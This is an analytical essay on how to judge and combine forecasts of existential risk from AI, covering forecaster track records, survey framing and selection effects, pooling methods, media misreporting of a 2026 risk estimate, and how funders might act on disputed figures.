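Forecasters who accept the same model of AI risk still put very different probabilities into it. If some of them could show that their judgement was better, the others' estimates would deserve less weight, and the uncertainty about total risk would shrink. The usual test is to set a deadline and see who was right, but Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that this doesn't help much with forecasts that everyone will die. Researchers have had to look for indirect evidence, such as forecasters' records on shorter-term questions and how well they predict one another's answers.

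### Forecasting records

Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored in the early 2010s. The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the research programme that won them. As Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain, the organisers chose events that looked between 10% and 90% likely, such as the collapse of the Assad regime in 2013. On more than 400 questions, the programme's average error was 25% to 70% lower than its rivals', which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. (The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened.)

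Most forecasters would put the probability of human extinction this century well below 10%. Tetlock and his co-authors expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and they say nobody knows how quickly it falls.

The XPT provides a newer test, because 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the participants on those questions. A companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

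| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would probably misjudge all four. Counted as a single test, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

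The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect rapid change.

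Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor advised anyone who uses these risk estimates at all to prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters had beaten specialists in earlier research (Narayanan and Kapoor 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*). The later XPT scores don't support that preference.

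The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, a participant's accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer their estimate of the risk by 2100.

A stronger link could still exist, because these questions were a poor test of it. Many asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Applied to extinction, the no-change rule gives a probability of zero every year, and it would be right until the year extinction happened.

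The AI results don't settle the long-run question either, because they concern how quickly AI improves, not what it does afterwards. Even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters gave a much lower chance of extinction than the experts did, so a superforecaster could admit to having been badly wrong about the speed of progress and still disagree with the experts about the danger. The XPT question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists also concerns only the speed of progress. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

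Smaller AI disasters might make a better test. Harford describes a project in which AI models forecast losses ranging from a thousand deaths to a tenth of humanity, and notes that people can at least observe the smaller ones. These might indicate something about the larger ones, but the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a lower chance of a global catastrophe than the experts did and a higher chance of a smaller AI disaster. A smaller disaster would therefore slightly favour the judgement of the group less worried about catastrophe.

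### Predicting other people's answers

For questions about 2050 and 2100, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting the superforecasters' and experts' answers. The assumption is that careful work brings people closer to the truth, so the best way to predict other careful people's answers is to work out the truth yourself. Reciprocal scoring has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring in some cases that researchers could check, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies.

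Participants who scored well gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports the medians for the top-scoring fifth of each group, 16 superforecasters and five AI experts.

| AI risk by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth | All AI experts | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Counting only the top scorers makes the disagreement between the two groups much smaller. The gap between their estimates of extinction risk falls from 2.6 percentage points to about 0.15, and the gap for catastrophe falls from 9.9 points to 1.2.

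The Forecasting Research Institute, which wrote up these results with Hadshar, cautions that there isn't enough evidence to say whether reciprocal scores track accuracy over long periods. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so they may simply know what their colleagues think. Five experts are also too few to say much about experts in general.

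The method also puts people with unusual views at a disadvantage. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. People often assume that others agree with them, and someone far from the median who does this will score badly whether or not their own estimate is right. A low score is good evidence that a person misjudged the other participants, but much weaker evidence that they misjudged AI.

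Karger and colleagues also found that this group's forecasts were especially extreme for distant dates but not near ones. They see this as a sign that people search more freely for confirming evidence when their forecasts won't be tested soon. That may be right, but people who sincerely expect danger only once AI is much more capable would show the same pattern.

The method may be harder to use in future tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the XPT's medians are now public, so a participant can predict other people's answers by starting from those medians. Estimates could then converge without anyone learning anything about the risk.

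Some other evidence about forecasting skill supports higher estimates. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement listed forecasters who had stood out in contests run by blogger Scott Alexander, including Samotsvety and the Metaculus community. Both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that his own relatively high estimates might have made him notice the pattern.

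### Odds and percentages

In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. When the survey asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. The first figure is 1.5 million times the second, so few respondents can have had a firm estimate in mind.

The survey changed both the probability format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, one person blamed the odds format, arguing that people mostly see odds used for lotteries and other remote chances, and percentages for things like elections. Another blamed the examples and suggested testing this by showing one group percentages next to rare events, such as the 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and another group odds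 next to common ones, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first commenter agreed but replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If, as he supposed, using odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the XPT medians for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for experts. The two groups would then nearly agree, and AI would add almost nothing to either group's total.

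An effect this large seems unlikely among experts, though there is little evidence either way. The median superforecaster gave a 0.0001% chance of extinction from AI by 2030, so the percentage format doesn't stop them from giving very small numbers. But the public's median answer to the same question was only 0.001%, and the public's estimate of total risk still changed a millionfold. People who build an estimate from steps, as Carlsmith did, may be less affected, because they mostly judge probabilities between 10% and 90% and then multiply them to get the small number.

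Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged in a podcast interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *#200*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the XPT's figures could be too high or too low. Until someone repeats the experiment with experts, experts' small estimates deserve less trust than their large ones. A question's wording could plausibly turn an estimate of 0.1% into 0.001%, but it is hard to imagine wording having as large an effect on someone who has argued for 50% for years.

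### Who answers the question

The people who give estimates are not a random sample of those who could. The XPT's experts had closer ties to effective altruism than its superforecasters did, and just over half of the experts dropped out. If everyone who left was less worried than everyone who stayed, the original group's median would be lower than every remaining expert's answer. Such a clean split is unlikely, but the remaining answers can't rule it out.

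One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed may be especially open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity, because spending months on a forecasting tournament is natural for a superforecaster but odd for an academic. He proposed recruiting university staff from unrelated fields, with similar demands on their time, to see whether they would be worried too.

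Narayanan and Kapoor think such selection inflates most published estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and in AI safety circles a high P(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters have a similar bias, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. But only 9% of the XPT's superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, so the overlap was probably small in that group.

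Lists of people's P(doom) also tend to leave out those with the lowest estimates, because many sceptics refuse to give a number. Yann LeCun has declined to do so, saying only that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause human extinction. The AI critic Gary Marcus has called extinction "pretty unlikely" without giving a number.

A survey's results could change a lot if the people who ignored it had different views from those who answered. In one version of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 10% and a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less. Suppose that for every two researchers who answered, one more ignored the survey but would have given nearly zero. Including those missing answers would lower the median from 10% to 1% and the mean by a third. Including missing pessimists would raise both, and nobody knows how many researchers of either kind ignored the survey.

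Selection is a good reason to distrust a group's average, but it doesn't show that any particular member is wrong. Someone may attend effective altruism meetups because they studied the arguments about AI and found them convincing. To discount that person's estimate of 20%, a critic would have to find a fault in the reasoning behind it.

### The argument that no number is justified

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that no valid method supports *any* estimate of existential risk from AI. They republished their essay in October 2026 and said the newer estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general. Both think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

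Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The most common is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. For AI, people have used the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

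A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones, and physics connects the size of asteroids with how often they strike and how much damage they do. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster's record can show skill at judging very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. With the logarithmic score, a standard measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better score. With the Brier score, it would take about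 a trillion.

Those figures are so large partly because the imagined forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences in the events they face affect their scores far more than the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. About a thousand such events would usually be enough for the logarithmic score to identify the better forecaster. Larger mistakes are even easier to detect. For example, a forecaster might give 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. That estimate implies a 95% chance that at least one of them will happen. If none does, the 1% looks much too high.

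Researchers can measure skill at forecasting rare events, though they need hundreds of them to do it. Finding events that resemble extinction from AI is harder. A forecaster who had done well on a thousand rare earthquakes and bank failures would have shown skill, but that skill might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules push estimates upwards. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so they say a person with a wide range of possible estimates should choose the high end. But they also note that the average of the range gets the best expected score. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%, the average is about 5%. This is close to the high end only on a logarithmic scale, and it is the correct probability for a person with those beliefs.

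### Refusing to give a number

A decision about AI still involves a judgement of how likely a catastrophe is, even if nobody writes it down. This is the main reply in Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman, who worked for Metaculus and, before that, the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that calling a risk "negligible" is already a forecast, and a vague one. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit "a range of possible estimates", and she asks what range they mean. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about probabilities.

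A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty works in both directions, so if governments should choose policies that help even when the risk is negligible, those policies should also help when it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a note to the essay that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle about who has to justify their estimate, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

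Tetlock and colleagues make a similar point about precaution. Someone can invent a story in which genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator destroys the world, and a government that acted on every such story would have to ban almost everything. To ignore some of the stories, it has to choose a probability below which it won't act.

These replies show that people can't avoid judging the probability, but not that anyone judges it well. Hickman's best example of a useful forecast is Metaculus's question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The community's probability rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still saying Russia wouldn't invade. The invasion began on 24 February. But these forecasters could watch the troops gather, knew of many earlier wars, and learned the answer within weeks.

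Leaving a risk out of a combined estimate has the same effect on the total as setting that risk to zero. If Ord had left AI out of his table because he couldn't justify a figure, his total would have been 8.7%.

### Pandemics and nuclear war under the same test

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about AI, and they say the lack of similar cases is a matter of degree. Their point about forecasting records applies equally to extinction from any other cause, because no forecaster has a record of predicting extinctions from engineered diseases or nuclear war.

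The evidence on nuclear war is better than the evidence on AI, but still far from what an insurer would want. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war. Hickman quotes the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compares forecasting nuclear use to forecasting the 2024 US presidential election from only the results before 1804. Physical models can at least limit the range of plausible estimates for how much soot and cooling a given war would cause, even if scientists disagree about the figures, but nothing similar limits estimates of what a superintelligent AI could do.

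Estimates of extinction risk from engineered pandemics, like those for AI, have to go beyond the available data. Researchers can count laboratory accidents and terrorist attacks, but they have to extrapolate from those counts to an event unlike any in the data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that AI has caused too few deaths even to establish a trend like the one for terrorism, and that such a trend would describe today's AI, not the future systems people worry about. But titotal adds that the data on existential risks in general are mostly unreliable in the range that matters.

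Applied consistently, the objection would therefore remove not only AI from Ord's table but also engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and the miscellaneous category that includes nanotechnology. The remaining causes add up to only 0.3%. Nearly all of that comes from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and those estimates also depend partly on guesswork. Someone who rejects every AI estimate for lack of a method but accepts Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics needs a separate reason for treating the two differently.

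## How should a combined existential risk figure be read and used?

Nobody has shown that one group's estimates of AI risk are better than another's, so most published figures pool many people's estimates into a single number. The method used to pool AI estimates can change the total existential risk estimate by more than all the other risks in Ord's table combined, while the method used for nuclear war barely affects it.

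### Three ways to pool

The most common ways to pool estimates are the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. With five estimates, for example, the geometric mean of odds is the fifth root of the five odds multiplied together, which is then converted back into a probability. The table applies these methods to two sets of invented estimates.

| Five invented estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
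|---|---|---|---|
| AI: 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 12.2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Nuclear war: 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% | 0.17% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The mean for AI is 12 times the other two figures, and 10 of its 12.2 percentage points come from the one forecaster who said 50%. In Ord's table, using 1% for AI gives a total existential risk of 9.6%, and using 12.2% gives 19.9%. Replacing his nuclear estimate of 0.1% with the nuclear mean of 0.17% raises the total by less than 0.1 percentage points.

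The real answers from the XPT follow the same pattern. The next table converts each participant's estimated probability of extinction by 2100 into a constant annual risk before pooling, and leaves out answers of zero.

| Annual risk of extinction from | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.120% | 0.013% | 0.0055% |
| Nuclear war | 0.021% | 0.0013% | 0.0009% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.0084% | 0.00006% | 0.00005% |
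| Any cause | 0.165% | 0.029% | 0.014% |

For both AI and nuclear war, the mean is about 22 times the geometric mean of odds, but the gap in percentage points is nearly six times as large for AI as for nuclear war. Using means, the AI figure is 73% of the figure for any cause, compared with 45% using medians and 40% using geometric means of odds. Someone could therefore truthfully report from the same answers that AI makes up most of the risk, or that it makes up less than half.

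One strange answer can also distort a mean. The highest estimate of natural extinction risk works out at 50% by 2100 and supplies about two-thirds of the mean for natural causes. That mean is roughly 1 in 12,000 per year, higher than the 1 in 14,000 that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall considered almost impossible given how long humans have survived. We therefore have good grounds for throwing out the highest answer for natural risks, but we have no similar evidence for deciding which AI answers to throw out.

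### The case for the geometric mean

The geometric mean of odds has a good record on ordinary questions. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues tested several ways of combining 1,300 people's forecasts about 69 geopolitical questions, and found the geometric mean of odds more accurate than the mean or the median. It also did slightly better on about 850 Metaculus questions, with an average error (Brier score) of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. But giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the method, and reduced even the mean's error to 0.122.

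This record may not carry over to extinction. Crowds of forecasters have often been underconfident, with pooled forecasts too close to 50%. The geometric mean is usually more extreme than the arithmetic mean, so it partly corrects for this. Nobody knows whether people who forecast extinction are underconfident too.

Supporters also like how the geometric mean treats very low estimates. Suppose an outsider puts the probability of an event at 10% and an insider with special knowledge puts it at 0.1%. If the insider said 0.01% instead, the mean would stay at about 5%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.0% to 0.3%. That drop is sensible if the insider's extra zero reflects knowledge, but in an extinction estimate it might only reflect how somebody worded the question. If the lowest of the five invented AI estimates changed from 0.01% to 1 in 100 million, the geometric mean would drop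 from 1.0% to 0.16%, while the mean and median would stay about the same. A single estimate of zero would bring the geometric mean to zero.

The order in which we pool forecasts and update them on new evidence affects the arithmetic mean of the probabilities but not the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and another gives 50%, and both then learn something that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Each should triple their odds, which raises their estimates to 2.9% and 75%. The geometric mean of odds rises from 9.1% to 23.2% in either order. The arithmetic mean is 39.0% if we update first and 50.7% if we average first.

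Defenders of the mean reply that evidence should also change how much we trust each forecaster. The forecaster who said 50% considered this evidence about twice as likely as the other did, and should now get about twice the weight. With those weights, updating first and then averaging also gives 50.7%, which removes the inconsistency. This is a good reply, but few people who average estimates adjust the weights this way.

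### The case for the mean and the median

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that taking the geometric mean of odds, which is the same as averaging log odds, breaks the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean gives every outcome 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.4% (before rounding). The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives each outcome a third.

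One reader suggested rescaling the three figures to add up to 100%. The essay's author replied that the probability of one outcome would then rise just because someone had also asked about the other two. This is a serious defect in a combined risk estimate, because its parts should be consistent with its total.

The mean also suits someone who thinks one of the forecasters is right but has no idea which, for the same reason it suited Bates's simulated worlds.

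Another reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* offered a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. A third reader replied with the same numbers in a different case. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine work from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked up the sequence, found it in every known variant of the Covid-19 virus, and says 1 in 10.

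The numbers alone don't show whether people who estimate AI risk at 50% have made a mistake or noticed something the others missed, so no formula can choose between these two cases. People who disagree about AI risk partly disagree about which is true.

The median limits the effect of outliers in both directions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, taking the median of the XPT participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. That result comes from short-run questions and doesn't show that the median beats other ways of combining forecasts. The median also ignores how far the other answers are from it. If the invented forecasters who said 10% and 50% both moved to 99%, the median for AI would still be 1%.

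No average can fall outside the range of the estimates it combines, but the right answer sometimes does. Suppose everyone starts at 10%, and two people find independent pieces of evidence that each raise the estimate to 25%. Someone who knew both pieces should estimate 50%. This limitation probably matters little for AI risk, because most forecasters have read the same arguments.

A figure for risk this century should also pool people's estimates for the whole century rather than their annual estimates. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and each is equally likely to be right. The chance of surviving a century is close to zero if the first expert is right and 90% if the second is, so overall it is about 45%. Averaging the annual risks to 5.05% and applying that for a hundred years gives a survival chance of less than 1%. This is too low because it ignores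 that surviving several decades would be strong evidence for the lower estimate.

The mean forecast is the easiest to defend as a basis for a decision, provided somebody has checked the most extreme answers. The median better describes what a typical forecaster thinks.

### Why the parts and the total differ

The XPT superforecasters' medians for extinction from each cause add up to only 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause is 1%. Medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total, and the annual figures above suggest that this explains much of the gap. Across all participants, the medians for AI, nuclear war and natural causes add up to only half the median for any cause, but the means add up to 90% of the mean for any cause. The remaining 10% is a plausible amount for engineered pandemics and everything else.

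The way the organisers collected the answers may have added to the mismatch. They asked about total risk separately, and they left engineered and natural pathogens out of the main tournament because funders worried that the discussion might spread dangerous information. Hadshar takes the pathogen estimates from a one-off survey after the tournament, which most but not all participants answered. So these estimates come from a slightly different group, and nobody debated them.

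The mismatch is smaller for global catastrophe than for extinction. The superforecasters' median estimates for catastrophe were 4% for nuclear war, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for pathogens and 0.05% for other natural causes. These add up to 8.0%, fairly close to their stated total of 9.05%. Extinction estimates include many tiny numbers and a few large ones, and medians for separate causes are least likely to add up to the median total when answers are that skewed.

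Anyone with the individual answers can avoid the problem by calculating each forecaster's total before pooling the totals. For readers with only the published medians, subtracting one from another may not give an exact answer.

### Reading a published total

A reader should start by finding the AI estimate within the total. If a source gives only a total, the reader can't tell whether a disagreement with it is about AI or about other risks. The superforecasters' 1% total is a good example to work through, because the Forecasting Research Institute published more detail behind it than most estimates have. Their AI estimate is 0.38%.

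It also helps to know the total without AI. For one person's estimates, this is

total without AI = 1 − (1 − total) / (1 − AI risk)

For the superforecasters this gives 0.62%, but adding up their medians for the other causes gives only 0.09%. The published medians can't narrow this down, so their estimate of non-AI risk is somewhere around 0.1% to 0.6%. Adding the AI experts' median of 3% brings the total to between 3.1% and 3.6%. A reader who trusts the superforecasters about everything except AI should use that total, which is about three times the superforecasters' headline figure.

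Estimates for separate scenarios are more useful than the full range of answers. The middle 90% of all XPT participants gave estimates between about 0.001% and 49% for extinction from any cause, which shows that they disagreed but not what they disagreed about. A scenario connects each number to a belief that readers can dispute. The LEAP figures for slow and rapid AI progress are a good example.

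Forecasters can disagree widely even when the confidence interval around their median is narrow. The top of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median estimate of total risk is only about twice the bottom. Quadrupling the number of forecasters would roughly halve the interval's width, but it wouldn't reduce their disagreement.

A short, fair report of this result might say that in 2022, superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, and that this figure would be well under 1% if AI risk were left out and over 3% if AI specialists' estimate of that risk replaced the superforecasters' own.

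### The "more than 10%" of September 2026

Most figures reach the public with much less context. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that the danger was real. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his post, in which he personally put the chance that "AI could kill all humans" at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

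Within days, the figure was being reported differently. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped "more than" from its headline, which turned a minimum into an estimate. The article's description added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in the sentence where Hubinger gave his figure. An estimate that assumes no safeguards can be much higher than one that allows for them, as Ord's 1 in 3 and 1 in 6 show.

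Some coverage also changed the deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post correctly but then restates it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* says "within the next decade" in the article but "this decade" in the summary at the top. Ten years from the post is September 2036, so fitting the same 10% into the time left before the end of 2030 more than doubles the annual risk. The mistake may come from Coxon's post, which said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

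The same summary attributes the estimate to "researchers" at Anthropic, but it came from one person, Hubinger. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that it was his personal view, not an official company estimate. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Anthropic declined to comment on the posts and that Hubinger said in a follow-up that current models pose a "low" risk. He was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

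Gold (2026) made a subtler change to Hubinger's wording in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, replacing a chance that AI "could kill" everyone with a chance that it "kills" everyone. Taken literally, "could kill" might mean only that AI is able to kill everyone, which is more likely than AI doing so. Gold's reading is probably what Hubinger meant, but it is still an interpretation.

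Other people's numbers from the same week may describe different events. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25% and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Amodei's figure was for a "catastrophic outcome", while Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Treating these figures as answers to one survey question would exaggerate how much these people agree.

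*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. The computer scientist Wendy Hall wondered whether some of the warning was marketing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A commercial motive would be a reason to check the claim carefully, but it would not make the claim false.

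Criticisms of the number itself were stronger. Gold argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science assume it is an expert's measurement, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that many of the AI researchers who worry about extinction know little about the fields, such as biology, in which they expect the disaster to begin. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to false authority. Hinton is also critical of the method, and told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability, presumably including himself, is "really just making a wild guess".

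These objections are good reasons not to treat 10% as a measurement, but the statement is still useful because it shows that someone who works on the problem every day thinks the danger is large and near. "I'm very worried" would have been harder to misquote, but as vague as "serious", the word Ord wanted to avoid.

Hubinger's figure for AI, at least 10% over ten years, is unusually high when read by these rules. Ord also gave AI 10%, but over a hundred years, which is about 1% per decade if the risk is constant. Hubinger's figure is therefore at least ten times Ord's over the same period. Ord's other risks would add about 0.9% per decade, so combining them with Hubinger's minimum gives a ten-year total of about 10.8%, almost all of it from AI. The median LEAP expert gave only 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, even though that question covered a longer period and counted any catastrophe that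 killed at least a tenth of humanity.

### When disagreement doesn't change the decision

People who disagree about the size of a risk may still want to do the same thing about it. Hadshar describes three questions in which the XPT's participants divided resources among risks. The resources were an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody had spent anything on preventing catastrophes. Participants answered before and after the tournament.

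Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of the extra money and of the researchers, even though the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups also gave AI the largest share of the $50 billion, except that after the tournament the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second.

The superforecasters gave more money to AI than to nuclear war, even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded by comparison. The next dollar should go wherever it reduces risk most, which depends on how much others already spend and on whether spending can reduce the risk at all.

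The agreement applies only to money already set aside for preventing catastrophes. The answers don't show how much the two groups think a government should take from schools or hospitals for that purpose, and an eightfold difference in risk could matter a great deal to that decision.

### What better information is worth

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two programmes. A pandemic programme would reduce existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. An AI programme would remove a twentieth of the existential risk from AI. The foundation thinks that risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%.

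| | If AI risk is 10% | If AI risk is 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI programme reduces risk by | 0.5 points | 0.005 points | 0.25 points |
| Pandemic programme reduces risk by | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Best choice if the foundation knew | 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.30 points |

Without more information, the foundation should choose the AI programme. A perfect study of AI risk would let it switch to the pandemic programme if that risk turned out to be low, raising the average benefit from 0.25 to 0.30 points. If the programmes' benefits shrink in proportion to their budgets, the foundation should be willing to spend up to about 16% of its money on such a study.

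A less reliable study could be worth nothing. Suppose it is right three times out of four. If it reports a low risk, there is still a 25% chance that the risk is 10%, so the foundation's estimate would be about 2.6%. The AI programme would then reduce risk by an average of 0.13 percentage points and still be the better choice. Since the foundation would make the same choice whatever the study found, it shouldn't pay for the study. To affect this decision, a study would have to be right more than about 81% of the time. That would be hard to achieve, given how little the participants in the 2023 study of AI disagreement expected even their best questions to change their minds.

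The two programmes are equally good when AI risk is 2%. The wide spread of estimates matters to this foundation only because some are above 2% and others below. The foundation could ignore the hundredfold disagreement about AI risk if the pandemic programme reduced risk by 0.6 points, because that programme would then be better even with an AI risk of 10%. It could also ignore the disagreement if the pandemic programme reduced risk by only 0.001 points, because the AI programme would then be better even with an AI risk of 0.1%.

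The choice of pooling method can also change the decision. The geometric mean of odds for 10% and 0.1% is about 1%, which is below the break-even point, so the foundation would choose pandemics if it used that method. It would choose AI if it used the arithmetic mean, which is 5.05%. The foundation should use the arithmetic mean because it thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right.

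A foundation comparing two programmes can also fund both or wait for better evidence. Funding both may be best because most programmes achieve less with each additional dollar. Waiting makes sense if the evidence will arrive soon and the delay would do little harm. It makes less sense if the danger might arrive first, and forecasters also disagree about whether it will.

### Inflated estimates and expected value

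The philosopher David Thorstad, whose estimate was the lowest among Carlsmith's reviewers, argues in his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks* that prominent estimates of existential risk are higher than the evidence supports. In *The Precipice*, Ord also warns against exaggeration, because people already tend to dismiss talk of existential risk as hyperbole. An inflated estimate does more than damage credibility if it draws money away from something that would have helped more.

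The usual reply is that expected value (the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability) stays large even if the estimates are much too high. Suppose a $1 billion programme removes a hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI. With about 8 billion people alive, the result depends on the risk as follows.

| Risk of extinction from AI | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 million | $125 |
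| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |

If a health programme could save lives for $5,000 each, the AI programme would still be better if the risk were 1%, a tenth of the original estimate. At 0.1% it would be worse. The reply therefore holds if the estimate is moderately exaggerated, but not if it is a hundred times too high, and published estimates differ by more than a factor of a hundred. The programme's effect is also a guess, and could easily be as inflated as the risk.

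Some defenders of the reply also count everyone who might live in the future, which makes the expected benefit enormous at any of these probabilities. But if an argument works no matter how small the risk is, it would also apply to the invented disasters that Tetlock and colleagues warn about.

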